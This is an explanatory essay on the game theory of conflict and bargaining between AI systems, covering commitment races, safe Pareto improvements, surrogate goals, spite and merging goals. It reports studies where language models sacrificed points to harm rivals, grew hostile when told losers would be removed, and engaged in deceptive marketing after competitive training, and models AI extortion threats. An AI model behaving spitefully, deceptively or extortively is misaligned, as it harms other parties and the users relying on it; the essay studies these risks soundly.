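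Outside inspectors could check how the code connects to those resources. They could also see secrets that neither side would show the other, and report only whether the system met the agreed conditions. But both sides would have to trust the inspectors, and a certificate describes a system only as it was on the day of the inspection, while developers can update software within minutes. Inspectors are also no better than anyone else at reading large networks, so they would have to rely heavily on tests, which a system may be able to recognise.

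Cryptography can replace some of this trust. A cryptographic commitment hides a message until the sender reveals it and prevents the sender from changing it in the meantime. Kalai and colleagues suggest that players in a joint lottery could each publish a large number that is the product of either two or three primes. Nobody else can practically work out which, but the player who built the number can prove it later by revealing the factors. A developer could also publish a fingerprint of its program before a negotiation and reveal the program afterwards. This would prove that the program hasn't changed, but not that the developer used it. Cryptographic proofs can show that a particular program produced a particular output without revealing the program, but for large neural networks this still takes far more computation than running the network.

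Smart contracts come closest to Tennenholtz's shared computer, and Cooper and colleagues list them among the things program games could model. Smart contracts are public programs that many computers run on a shared ledger, so no single owner can secretly replace one. Two AI systems could each place a deposit in such a contract, and each would lose its deposit if it defected. The deposit would work like the fine *f* in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but no court would have to find the player who broke the agreement. However, a smart contract controls only what is on its ledger. It cannot stop an army or shut down a data centre, and it relies on someone to report truthfully what happens outside the ledger. A deposit large enough to deter an attack may also be more than either side can afford, especially if the winner stands to gain nearly everything.

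## How can firm commitments themselves cause a fight?

A device that can bind its owner to cooperate can usually also bind its owner to a demand or a threat. The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why a bargainer might want this. In one of his examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer and no more than $16,000 to anyone else. Any price in between suits both sides, so they could haggle for a long time. Suppose the buyer first makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, forfeiting $5,000 if he pays more. Paying even a dollar more would then cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. Once the seller has seen the bet, she can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

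The buyer wins by making one of his own options worse. A driver in the game of Chicken could do the same by throwing the steering wheel out the window where the other driver can see it. The tactic fails if both sides use it. If the seller has already made a similar bet not to accept less than $20,000, there is no sale, even though both would have gained from one.

### The demand game

The simplest model of this problem is the Nash demand game. Suppose two AI agents dispute 100 units of computing power. Each locks in a demand of 30, 50 or 70 units before seeing the other's. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each agent gets what it demanded. Otherwise they fight, and both get nothing.

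A thinks B will demand 30 with probability 0.8 and 50 with probability 0.2.

| A's demand | If B demands 30 | If B demands 50 | A's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 70 | 70 | 0 (fight) | 56 |

A therefore demands 70, as it would whenever it thought the probability of B demanding 30 was above 5/7, or about 0.71. If B has the same beliefs about A, it also demands 70, and they fight. Each expected 56 units on average but gets nothing, when both could have had 50.

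Neither agent had private information about its strength, and each chose the best demand given its beliefs. Those beliefs were wrong, but the agents might have had good evidence for them, for example if most agents they had met before gave way.

Correct beliefs would not guarantee peace either. The game has three peaceful equilibria, in which the demands are 30 and 70, 50 and 50, or 70 and 30. In another equilibrium, each agent demands 70 with probability 4/7 and 30 otherwise. A demand for 30 then always gets 30, and a demand for 70 gets 70 × 3/7 = 30 on average, so neither agent can do better by changing its strategy. Both demand 70, and therefore fight, about a third of the time.

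Letting the agents read each other's code does not remove the problem. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example in which two AI assistants have to agree on a time for a meeting. Each owner's favourite slot is worth 3 to that owner and 1 to the other, and a third slot is worth 1 to both. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both owners get 0. Suppose each owner expects the other to submit a program that asks for its owner's favourite slot but gives way to any program that always insists. The best response is to submit a program that always insists. If both owners reason this way, neither program gives way. Even though the programs can read each other perfectly, this doesn't prevent the conflict, because the owners chose them beforehand.

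### Why agents might rush to commit

If B learns that A has bound itself to demand 70, the best B can do is demand 30. Committing first is therefore an advantage. In the 2019 forum post *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, warned that agents who care about consequences may want to bind themselves as early as possible, even before they have thought carefully about what they are committing to.

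Thinking about a rival takes time, and it can also put an agent at a disadvantage. If B works out that A is going to be stubborn, B has a reason to give way, and if A foresees this, A has a reason to be stubborn. An agent might therefore gain by committing before thinking about its rival at all, so that the rival can't influence it by being predictable.

In a race to commit first, both sides may also commit at the same time. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) describes two AI systems that can each build a successor bound to demand 60% of a resource, but that each need some time to verify what the other has done. During that delay, both may lock in the 60% demand. Faster verification would shorten the delay, but if AI systems could also bind themselves faster, they might be just as likely to commit at the same time.

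Refusing to look at a rival's commitment can be a tactic too. Schelling pointed out that a threat works only if it reaches its target, so a target can sometimes prevent a threat by being impossible to contact. In the demand game, A gains by announcing a commitment to 70 only if B hears about it and responds, so A has no reason to announce one if it knows B will not look. The tactic is risky because A might also refuse to look. Each agent then chooses its demand without knowing the other's, and they may fight for the reasons above.

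An agent could instead adopt a policy of never giving way to a rival that rushed to commit. If every agent were known to have this policy, rushing would gain nothing. But the policy is itself a commitment, and it deters only rivals that learn about it before they commit. If a rival has already committed, the policy causes the fight it was supposed to prevent. Two agents could also disagree about which of them rushed and which was defending itself.

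### When commitments sometimes fail

The economist Vincent Crawford formalized Schelling's idea in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982). In his model, two bargainers each decide whether to try to commit to a demand before they know how hard it will be to back down. Each then learns this for themselves and either gives way or holds firm. Crawford showed that both may rationally try to commit even though they know this could end in deadlock.

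Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached a stronger conclusion in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (2008). In their model, each attempt to commit slightly lowers a bargainer's payoff and succeeds with the same probability, *q*. If only one bargainer succeeds, the other gives way. Ellingsen and Miettinen proved that if *q* is below 1, both bargainers try to commit to taking everything. This is the only outcome left after repeatedly ruling out strategies that are always worse than some alternative. Conflict occurs when both attempts succeed, which has probability *q*².

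Suppose 100 units are at stake and *q* is 0.9. If neither attempt succeeds, the bargainers share the units equally. Expecting B to try for all 100 units, A compares two options:

- If A doesn't try to commit, it gets 50 units when B's attempt fails and nothing otherwise, which is 5 on average.
- If A also tries for all 100, it gets 100 when only its own attempt succeeds (probability 0.09) and 50 when both fail (probability 0.01). This is 9.5 on average.

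A therefore tries to commit, as long as the attempt itself takes less than 4.5 off its payoff. B reasons the same way, and they fight 81% of the time. Both would be far better off if neither could commit, because each would then get 50.

Committing helps only if the demand is large. Suppose B tries to commit to 60, and A considers committing to the remaining 40. Without committing, A would get 40 by giving way if B's attempt succeeded, and 50 if it failed, so A gains nothing by committing to 40.

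If *q* is exactly 1, two peaceful outcomes also become possible, in which one bargainer commits and takes everything. If *q* is below 1, better commitment devices lead to more fighting. Raising *q* from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the probability of conflict from 25% to 81%. AI systems that were good but not perfect at binding themselves could therefore do worse than people who can hardly bind themselves. The result applies to simple commitments that ignore what the other side has done, so it does not rule out solutions that use conditional commitments.

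### Why more credible threats could do more damage

A threat is a commitment to harm someone unless they meet a demand. Suppose A can destroy 60 units of B's resources by using up 10 of its own, and threatens to do so unless B hands over 20. If A cannot bind itself to carry out the threat, B can safely refuse, because A would then lose 10 units and gain nothing by following through. If A can bind itself, B does better to hand over 20 than to lose 60.

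Clifton and colleagues warned that making commitments more credible could encourage parties to make more threats and so increase the total losses from conflict. Their only support was a mention of some internal modelling at their institute, but a simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose both sides know the probability that A's commitment device works, but B can't tell whether it has worked in a particular case. Suppose also that one target in ten has bound itself never to pay.

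If the device works 20% of the time, a target that refuses loses 12 units on average. That is less than the 20 units A demands, so no target gives in and A has no reason to make threats. If the device works half the time, a target that refuses loses 30 units on average, so nine in ten give in. A now threatens everyone and carries out 5% of its threats. The two sides lose a total of 70 units when a threat is carried out, which averages 3.5 units per threat made. With a perfect device, A carries out 10% of its threats and the average loss rises to 7 units.

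Transparency can have the same effect, since a rival that can read an agent's code can see that the agent's threat is real. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, notes that this might make aggressive commitments more attractive.

### Disagreement about what is fair

The agents in the demand game might avoid a fight if both insisted on a fair division, but they could disagree about what is fair. Suppose they are dividing 100 units of computing power, and A gains 1 point from each unit while B gains 3. Splitting the units equally gives A 50 points and B 150. Splitting the points equally gives A 75 units and B 25, for 75 points each. Maximizing the total points gives all the units to B.

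Formal theories of bargaining don't settle which division is fair. Nash's bargaining solution is the division that maximizes the product of the two gains, which here is the equal split of the units (50 × 150 = 7,500, compared with 75 × 75 = 5,625). A could argue that equal gains are fairer. If A binds itself to demand 75 units and B to demand 50, they fight, even though each asks only for what it considers fair. This is also a problem for Dai's suggestion that AI systems could feed their utility functions into a formal rule.

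Stastny and colleagues studied this problem in learning algorithms in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021). Methods that produce cooperation when there is one obvious cooperative outcome often failed when there were several and the agents followed different standards of fairness. They then designed agents that could switch to another standard in some circumstances. These agents cooperated significantly more often, but some failures remained, because an agent that accepts more standards is also easier to exploit.

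Greater intelligence might not lead AI systems to the same standard. The Center on Long-Term Risk's paper argues that there may be no single rational way to act in such situations, and that even extremely capable agents might start from different assumptions or take different shortcuts in their reasoning.

### Commitments that can bend

An agent could try to avoid fights by making its demand conditional. It might demand 70 units but accept 30 if the other side's demand is incompatible. But a rival who knows this will demand 70. DiGiovanni notes that an AI system might therefore prefer an unconditional commitment, even though it could make a more flexible one.

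Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed a compromise in which an agent sometimes accepts a demand it considers unfair, but not often enough for the other agent to gain by making it. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units. A thinks an even split is fair, but B demands 60. If A accepts with a probability just below 5/6, A gets about 33 units on average and B gets slightly less than 50, so B gains nothing by pretending to think 60 is fair. If B sincerely thinks 60 is fair, the two agents fight about one time in six instead of every time.

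Punishment could also depend on the size of the disagreement. A commenter on DiGiovanni's later work described two agents that each demand 51% of a resource and destroy part of each other's share in proportion to how far they fall short of that demand. Each ends up with 47%, so demands that overlap by two percentage points waste only 6% of the resource.

Clifton and colleagues suggested adding a second round of bargaining for agents whose original commitments are incompatible, and a third if the second fails. But an agent that expects a generous second round has less reason to be moderate in the first. A fallback therefore has to make conflict less destructive without rewarding the side that demanded more.

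### Surrogate goals

One proposal for doing this applies to threats. An AI system adopts a surrogate goal, which means it starts to care about something harmless in addition to what it or its owner really values. Clifton and colleagues gave the example of a system that responds to a threat to simulate clouds as it would to a threat against its overseer's real interests.

In the earlier example, A could destroy 60 units of B's resources by spending 10 of its own. Suppose B builds a successor that treats simulated clouds as being as bad as losing the 60 units, and A would need to spend only 9 units to simulate them. A now prefers to threaten B with clouds. If B is one of the nine targets in ten that pay, it still pays 20 units. If it refuses, A simulates the clouds, and the only real loss is the 9 units A spends. With a perfect commitment device, the average loss per threat falls from 7 units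 to 0.9.

Surrogate goals therefore reduce the damage when extortion fails, but they don't prevent extortion. For them to work, B must be just as likely to give in to the new threat as to the old one. If B were less likely to give in, A would go back to threatening B's real interests, and if B were more likely to, A would gain more by making threats. A must also believe that B really has the new goal, which could be hard to prove if B is a neural network.

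According to DiGiovanni, surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. An agent that already knew failed threats would be harmless might take more risks when deciding which threats to resist. Developers could also rule out surrogate goals by accident. A strict ban on an AI system changing its values without human approval is a reasonable safety measure, but DiGiovanni points out that it would prevent the system from adopting a surrogate goal if it could no longer reach any humans.

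### Safe Pareto improvements

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed a more general theory in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022). They considered people who send representatives to bargain for them and can't assign probabilities to what the representatives will do. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves no party worse off, whatever demands they would have made. For example, two sides could let their representatives bargain as before but agree that, if the talks fail, a lottery with the same odds as a war will decide who gets the disputed territory. Or they could agree to honour the result of a simulated war. DiGiovanni compares these arrangements to customs such as single combat, in which two champions fought in place of their armies.

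DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé asked whether agents who do assign probabilities would choose such an arrangement for themselves. They studied programs that read each other's code and can renegotiate:

1. The program checks whether the other program is also willing to renegotiate. If not, it bargains in its usual way.
2. If both are willing, it works out what would happen if both bargained in their usual way.
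3. If the result would be wasteful and both programs accept the same improvement on it, they carry out the improvement. Otherwise they keep to the original result.

In the demand game, two programs that each demand 70 would usually fight and get 0. Suppose they agree that if their demands clash, each will take 30 units and the other 40 will go unused. They still make the same demands, but each gets 30 instead of 0.

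A fallback of 30 units each wastes 40 of the 100 units when demands clash, but it discourages B from being stubborn. B gains nothing by clashing with A's demand for 70, because it could get the same 30 by giving way. If B knew that a clash would lead to an equal split, it would also demand 70 and get 50, which would reduce A's share from 70 to 50.

The fallback gives each agent the lowest payoff it could get from any efficient outcome, meaning one with no possible Pareto improvement. In this version of the game, the efficient outcomes give the agents 30 and 70, 50 and 50, or 70 and 30, so the lowest payoff for each is 30. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, agents always expect to do at least as well with a program that is willing to renegotiate up to this point. If both choose such programs, each is guaranteed at least the fallback payoff. They don't have to agree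 on one improvement beforehand, because each program can offer a set of acceptable ones.

The guarantee's value depends on the dispute. If the agents could divide the 100 units in any proportion, one efficient division would give A nothing, so the guarantee would be worth no more to A than fighting. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that renegotiation can't guarantee more than this minimum.

The proof relies on several strong assumptions:

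- The agents submit their programs independently of one another, so neither can influence the other by going first.
- They know each other's payoffs and can read each other's code precisely, including how a program would have responded to a different opponent.
- They don't expect other programs to punish them for being willing to renegotiate.
- They choose to renegotiate if they expect to do equally well either way.

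DiGiovanni has since questioned some of this work. An agent might check only whether its rival uses safe Pareto improvements, without examining the rival's program closely, and demand more if the rival does. He also thinks one of the paper's algorithms needs changing, because it offers the fallback even to rivals that bargain more aggressively. He expects that the offer can be made conditional, but he had not yet formally confirmed that this works.

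The arrangement is safe only if the demands stay the same, and agents who expect a less harmful outcome when demands clash may demand more. Suppose A thinks B will demand 30 with probability 0.6 and 50 otherwise. Without a fallback, demanding 70 is worth 42 to A on average, less than the 50 it gets by demanding 50, so A demands 50 and there is no fight. With a fallback of 30, demanding 70 is worth (0.6 × 70) + (0.4 × 30) = 54, so A demands 70.

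DiGiovanni describes two conditions that could prevent this. The first is that an agent makes the same demand whether or not its rival takes part in the arrangement. The second, which is stricter, is that the agent makes the demand it would have made had it known beforehand that the rival would not take part. In the example, A breaks the stricter condition because it demands more only when it expects the fallback. It is still an open question whether rivals would need to insist on the stricter condition.

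### Bargaining without equilibrium

*A high-level model of AI bargaining*, which DiGiovanni published in June 2026, drops some of the assumptions behind the earlier proof. Two agents first prepare to bargain and then bargain through programs. The first phase lasts until each knows which program the other has committed to. During this phase, an agent can do three things at any time:

- It can commit to a program, or to a limit on which programs it might use, such as never accepting less than 50%.
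- It can open or close a channel through which it learns about the other agent's commitments.
- It can prepare, for example by thinking more or by developing better ways to bind itself.

The agents can now commit at different times and in stages, and their abilities can change. An agent that can't yet bind itself to the sophisticated program it wants to use might close its channel until it can, so that its rival gains nothing by committing to a high demand first. The model still assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that the agents have no private information. It includes only two agents, so it leaves out their reputations with others, as well as the choices of human developers.

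Standard game theory usually assumes that rational agents reach an equilibrium, but this model, like the earlier proof, does not. DiGiovanni defended leaving out this assumption in a sequel, *Taboo "equilibrium"*, by examining three ways B might try to make its demand compatible with A's.

B could look at A's program before choosing its own, but A's program might demand more from any rival that looked first, because looking suggests the rival is ready to adapt. B could instead choose without looking and submit a program that lowers its demand after a clash, but A's program might demand more from programs of that kind. B might also hope that A reasons the same way and so will reach a compatible decision. DiGiovanni doubts this is reliable, since two agents can accept the same theory of rational choice and still notice different evidence or model the situation differently.

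In the first two cases, B can lower the risk of a fight only by accepting a higher risk of a bad deal. B may prefer to stay uncertain about A, and may then fail to choose the best response to what A actually does. DiGiovanni argues only that agents' being rational and able to make conditional commitments does not guarantee that their demands will be compatible. He does not claim that such agents must fight, or that risking a fight would be rational for them.

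One objection is that agents could learn what to expect from each other. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that, under certain conditions, rational players who face each other repeatedly come to play an equilibrium. DiGiovanni replies that an agent's behaviour in past disputes may be a poor guide to a new one with much higher stakes, especially if the agent has changed its own expectations since then. This is a good reply for a single dispute over a very large prize, but a weaker one for agents that bargain over similar things every day, because they would have plenty of relevant evidence.

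Another 2026 sequel covers reasons an agent might refuse a safe Pareto improvement. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, the obstacles discussed in the sequel are the incentive to make higher demands, the wish to signal aggressiveness, and disagreement over which improvement to use. In the original demand game, A thought B would demand 30 with probability 0.8. With a fallback of 30 units, A can expect (0.8 × 70) + (0.2 × 30) = 62 units from demanding 70. Refusing the fallback to look more willing to fight would leave A better off only if it raised the probability that B demands only 30 from 0.8 to more than 62/70, or about 0.89.

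## What changes when the agents' goals diverge?

Agents with different goals can often help each other. Suppose one AI system wants as many paperclips as possible and another wants as many thumbtacks, and each owns 10 tonnes of steel and 10 tonnes of brass. The first can make 3 boxes of paperclips from a tonne of steel but only 1 from a tonne of brass. The second can make 3 boxes of thumbtacks from a tonne of brass but only 1 from a tonne of steel. Without trading, each makes 40 boxes. If the first trades its brass for the second's steel, each makes 60.

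Two agents can compete for the same resource without having opposed goals. If both worked best with steel, they would have nothing to swap. But fighting over the steel would destroy some of it, so both would still do better by dividing it peacefully.

Two agents' goals are fully opposed when any change that helps one hurts the other, a situation game theorists call zero-sum. In chess, for example, no result is better for both players than another. A fight between such agents isn't a costly conflict by the usual definition, however much it destroys, because no other outcome would be better for both. Proof and binding promises can't prevent such a fight, since they only help parties reach an outcome they all prefer.

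### How spite narrows the bargaining range

Many disputes fall between these extremes. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, call an agent spiteful if, at least in some conditions, it values frustrating other agents' preferences for its own sake. This includes a general wish to harm others, vengefulness, and hostility towards a particular group, but not punishing cheats only to discourage cheating.

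The earlier war model can illustrate how much spite matters. A and B dispute a prize worth 1, A would win a war with probability *p*, and fighting reduces their payoffs by *cA* and *cB*. Suppose each side also values a loss to the other at *s* times an equal gain to itself.

1. If A gets a share *x* in peace, B gets 1 − *x*. A values this at *x* − *s*(1 − *x*), which equals (1 + *s*)*x* − *s*.
2. War gives A *p* − *cA* on average and gives B 1 − *p* − *cB*. A values this at (*p* − *cA*) − *s*(1 − *p* − *cB*), which equals (1 + *s*)*p* − *s* − *cA* + *s* × *cB*.
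3. A therefore prefers peace if *x* is above *p* − (*cA* − *s* × *cB*)/(1 + *s*).
4. By the same reasoning, B prefers peace if *x* is below *p* + (*cB* − *s* × *cA*)/(1 + *s*).
5. The distance between these limits is (*cA* + *cB*)(1 − *s*)/(1 + *s*).

If the sides are evenly matched and each loses 0.1 by fighting, the range shrinks quickly:

| Value of *s* | Shares for A that both sides prefer to war | Width of the range |
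|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | About 0.47 to 0.53 | About 0.07 |
| 1 | None | 0 |

These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody knows what value of *s* would describe a future AI system. But they show that spite makes war less painful, because the other side's losses partly make up for one's own, and makes concessions more painful, because the other side gains whatever one gives up. When *s* reaches 1, the dispute is zero-sum.

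If only one side is spiteful, the width is (*cA* + *cB*)/(1 + *s*). At *s* = 1 this is 0.10, half the original width. One side's spite can't eliminate the range unless that side places no value on its own gains.

Clifton pointed out that preferences like these also worsen the other causes of conflict. In the earlier example of private information, A risked war by demanding 0.80 only if it thought the chance that B was reluctant was above 0.375. If A values B's losses at half its own gains, this threshold falls to about 0.29. When the chance is 0.3, an A without spite demands 0.55 and avoids war, but a spiteful A demands 0.80 and fights 70% of the time.

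### Agents that are hard to satisfy

Clifton calls an agent unforgiving if it would rather punish a rival forever than accept any settlement except the one it prefers. Two such agents that prefer different settlements behave as though they had made incompatible commitments, although neither chose to make one. A fallback settlement for when their demands clash wouldn't help, because each would rather keep punishing the other than accept it. Clifton thought that complete unforgivingness and pure spite were both quite unlikely.

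Agents that enjoy gambling are easier to deal with, because they still prefer a peaceful lottery for the whole prize to war. They only need a way to hold the loser to the result.

Current language models seem to dislike risk. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments that differed in expected return and risk. All twelve were risk-averse, though some much more than others. The models had to answer immediately with a single letter, and a choice between investments may not predict how a model would act in a dispute. Buchanan and Foster also retrained one open model to match preset levels of risk tolerance, so developers can change this preference.

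All-or-nothing goals can leave agents with no reason to avoid a destructive war. Suppose two AI systems each need at least 60% of a computing cluster to complete a project, and a smaller share is useless to them. Each has an even chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the cluster. The winner would still have 80%, which is enough. War therefore gives each system a 50% chance of completing its project, the same as a coin toss for the cluster would, so neither gains by avoiding the war.

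The same kind of goal can also make peace easy. If each system needed only 40% of the cluster, an even split would satisfy both completely, and they would have no reason to risk a war.

### How training might select for spite

Developers could produce spiteful AI systems unintentionally, for example by selecting them on how well they do compared with their opponents. Suppose an agent can either gain 2 points, or lose 1 point to make its rival lose 4. Training that rewards the agent's own score favours the first action, but training that rewards its lead over its rival favours the second, which adds 3 points to that lead instead of 2.

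Biologists and economists have studied a similar effect in evolution. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) restates a 2003 model by Morgan and Steiglitz. In standard models of selection, a strategy spreads if it does better than the population average, which rules out spite. Morgan and Steiglitz assumed instead that a strategy spreads if it does better than the opponent it has just met. Its payoff minus the opponent's then matters, as it does for an agent with *s* = 1, so spite can evolve.

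Group size also seems to matter. An agent with only one rival can improve its relative position by harming that rival. But in a population of 100, an agent that accepts a loss to harm one rival also helps the other 98, who lose nothing. *Prejudice driven spite* (2025) models the evolution of players who bargain over how to split a sum. Under strong selection, spite was less common in populations of 100 than in populations of 10 or 20. This suggests that contests between two agents are the most likely to encourage spite.

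Developers already train language models on zero-sum games. *SPIRAL* (2025) describes a method in which models play two-player games of this kind against themselves, and reports that the reasoning skills they develop carry over to other tasks. In these games, a model that wants to win behaves the same as one that wants its opponent to lose, so the reward can't favour either motive. In a dispute where both sides could gain, only the desire to see the opponent lose would cause trouble.

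Macé and colleagues described other ways AI systems might become spiteful. One is that spite can be useful in bargaining. In the illustration above, A accepts any share above 0.40 if it has no spite, but refuses anything below about 0.47 if *s* = 0.5. If B can see this, it has to offer more. A system might also learn spite by imitating people who retaliate when retaliation doesn't benefit them.

Untested punishments are another possible source of conflict. Suppose training produces agents that cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal forever. Since no agent betrays another, the punishment never happens during training, so nothing discourages the agents from making it far too harsh. They might then carry it out after a misunderstanding in the real world.

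Macé and colleagues suggested selecting agents on their absolute scores, replacing zero-sum games with other tasks that teach the same skills, and removing spiteful examples from training data. They focused on preferences because an agent will usually try to preserve what it values, so an early change might last even if developers failed to give the system its intended goals. They weren't confident that this would work. They also acknowledged that rivals might offer worse deals to a system that seemed less spiteful, but expected the effect to be small, partly because rivals might not know how spiteful it was.

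### Are current language models spiteful?

*neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues, 2025) tested eight language models for envy. Each model chose among four ways of giving points to itself and another model, and could change its choice after learning who was ahead and what the other model had supposedly chosen. In one version, the options included taking 5 points and giving the other model 7, or taking 4 and giving it 2. Choosing the second over the first gives up 1 point to reduce the other model's score by 5. A model that cared only about the two payoffs would do this only if it valued each point the other lost at least 0.2 times as much as a point of its own.

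Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral Small 3.2 consistently chose the second option. Ramamoorthy and colleagues nevertheless described Mistral Small as cooperative, because it justified its choice by appealing to fairness. Llama 4 Maverick went further and sometimes accepted losses to impose large penalties on the other model. Grok 3 mini mostly maximised its own points.

These results are weak evidence of spite. The instructions presented the game as an evaluation scored out of 100, and Claude's explanation referred to a competitive evaluation. A model that believes its task is to beat an opponent will give up points to stay ahead, even if it doesn't value the opponent's loss for its own sake. The points were also worth nothing outside the game, and newer models have since replaced the ones in the study.

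Results in other games are mixed. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) tested Google's Gemma in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can reject the proposal, leaving both with nothing. A spiteful player might reject a small offer because it loses little and the proposer loses a lot. Gemma accepted any positive offer. Its estimated dislike of being ahead was stronger than its dislike of being behind, the reverse of the usual human pattern.

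*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents contributed to a common fund and could then pay to punish one another. Some models punished the agents that had contributed most, while a model with 32 billion parameters mainly punished those that had contributed least. When people play this game, the option to punish raises contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens, but among the models it lowered them slightly. People who punish generous contributors may be retaliating for earlier punishment. The models showed almost no sign of retaliation, and those most inclined to punish high contributors did so from the first round. They might have been trying to harm others, but they may also have misunderstood what the punishment was for.

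Competitive instructions can make models more hostile. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) told models that their debate was a zero-sum game and that the losers would be removed from the platform. On a persuasion task with four models, a hostility score covering boasting, insults and similar behaviour rose from 0.27 to 1.18, and a measure of factual accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.26. Adding a judge that gave fair comments on the task reduced the hostility score to 0.71. A few sentences in the instructions caused the change, which shows how easily models adopt a competitive manner but doesn't show that they value an opponent's loss.

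Training that rewards competitive success can also produce harmful behaviour that nobody asked for. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated audiences and found that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Deceiving customers to sell more is selfish rather than spiteful, though.

It is also unclear whether simple tests can measure a model's spite. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compared fifteen standard preference tests with language models' behaviour in three games where individual and group interests conflict. Preferences estimated from the tests did not consistently predict behaviour in the games, but a statistical model fitted to one game did help predict behaviour in the others. To learn how spiteful a system is, developers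 should therefore probably watch it in disputes where it can gain by settling, instead of asking it to divide points.

### Merging two goals into one

Agents whose different goals make them compete could try to replace those goals with a shared one. In Dai's 2008 proposal for merging, two systems build a successor that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions. They have to check the successor only once, while building it, which Dai thought would be much easier than proving what code an existing system was running. He suggested that any society of AI systems might voluntarily merge into one this way.

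The weighted average comes from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose two agents and their successor all maximise expected utility and have the same beliefs. Suppose also that the successor prefers one option to another whenever both agents do, and is indifferent whenever both are. Harsanyi's theorem implies that the successor must maximise a weighted sum of the two agents' utilities. A successor with any other utility function would sometimes pass up a change that both agents wanted.

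The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and a poor choice can leave one agent with nothing. Suppose a successor has 100 units of material, and each unit can make either 1 paperclip or 2 thumbtacks. If the successor gives equal weight to each paperclip and each thumbtack, it makes 200 thumbtacks and no paperclips, because each unit is worth twice as much as thumbtacks. This outcome is efficient, but the paperclip maximiser would have done better by fighting if it had any real chance of winning.

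Changing the weights doesn't fully solve the problem. If a paperclip counts twice as much as a thumbtack, the successor is indifferent between all ways of dividing the material. If a paperclip counts for slightly more, the successor makes only paperclips. A commenter in the 2019 discussion pointed out that chance events might determine which goal is easier to achieve, so the agents couldn't reliably correct the weights beforehand.

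The extreme result occurs because each extra unit of material is as valuable as the last. If each extra paperclip or thumbtack were worth less than the one before, the successor would make some of each. The agents could also toss a coin to decide which goal gets all the material. On average this gives them 50 paperclips and 100 thumbtacks, the same as an even split, but one agent ends up with nothing.

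Equal weights also have no clear meaning until the agents agree on units of utility. An agent that counts boxes of 100 paperclips makes the same decisions as one that counts single paperclips, but its utility numbers are a hundred times smaller. Choosing the weights is therefore another way of bargaining over who gets what, and agents could disagree about it just as they do about fairness.

Merging does not help agents whose goals are completely opposed. If A values every outcome at its own gain minus B's, and B does the reverse, the two values always add up to zero, so a successor that weights them equally would be indifferent between all outcomes. If each agent instead subtracts only the same fraction *s* of the other's gain, each gain adds more to the sum than the other agent's spite subtracts, and the successor maximises their total gains.

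### Building a successor that both sides trust

Merging is most useful when two sides can't make peace because one would later break the deal. In the earlier example of shifting power, A attacked because B would have broken their deal once B grew stronger. If they built a successor this year to carry out that deal and handed everything to it, B would no longer control the strength it needed to demand more. Clifton described a similar arrangement in which the successor's goal is to follow a treaty.

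The transfer is the difficult step. If A hands over its resources first, B can keep its own and attack the half-equipped successor. The agents could transfer a little at a time, or put everything under joint control first, but either agent could still hide some resources or a copy of itself. Inspecting the successor isn't simple either if it is a large neural network, because one side could tamper with its training without the other noticing. Building the successor jointly has an advantage over inspecting a finished system because both sides can watch the process, but it doesn't make the result easy to understand.

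Dai also considered minds that can't merge but can change themselves. A group of them could agree to adopt the same combined utility function, with a trusted third party checking that each has done so. He noted that this process might stop when only two groups were left, because no third party would remain.

### When the merging agents disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that both agents have the same beliefs. In 2008 Dai suggested that the successor could average their beliefs as well as their utilities. Andrew Critch showed in 2017 that if the agents' beliefs differ, an agreement that both consider efficient works more like a bet.

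Suppose A thinks there is an 80% chance that a mine contains ore, B thinks there is a 20% chance, and they have 100 units of some other resource to divide. An even split gives each 50. They could instead build a successor that devotes all 100 units to A's goal if the mine contains ore and to B's goal if it doesn't. Each expects 80 units from this arrangement, so both prefer it to the even split.

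In Critch's result, the successor gives more weight over time to whichever agent's beliefs predicted events better. If A and B start with equal weights and the mine contains ore, their weights become 0.8 and 0.2, a ratio of 4 to 1. After three separate outcomes that favor A this strongly, the ratio would be 64 to 1. Both agents accept this at the start because each expects to be right. But the loser might end up with almost nothing and wish it had never merged. It couldn't then back out of the agreement, because it would no longer control the successor.

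Dai suggested in 2019 that agents able to merge would choose ways of making decisions that avoid this problem. He suspected one existing decision theory already avoided it, but said he hadn't spent much time on the question.

### Do trained systems have goals that can be merged?

Commenters on Dai's 2019 post objected that a neural network's goals might be hidden in its weights in a form that nobody can write down. Dai replied that the agents could, without writing their goals down, find the parts of their networks that represent them and build a successor that maximises a weighted average of those parts' outputs. He accepted that they would probably have to look inside the networks to set the weights in that average.

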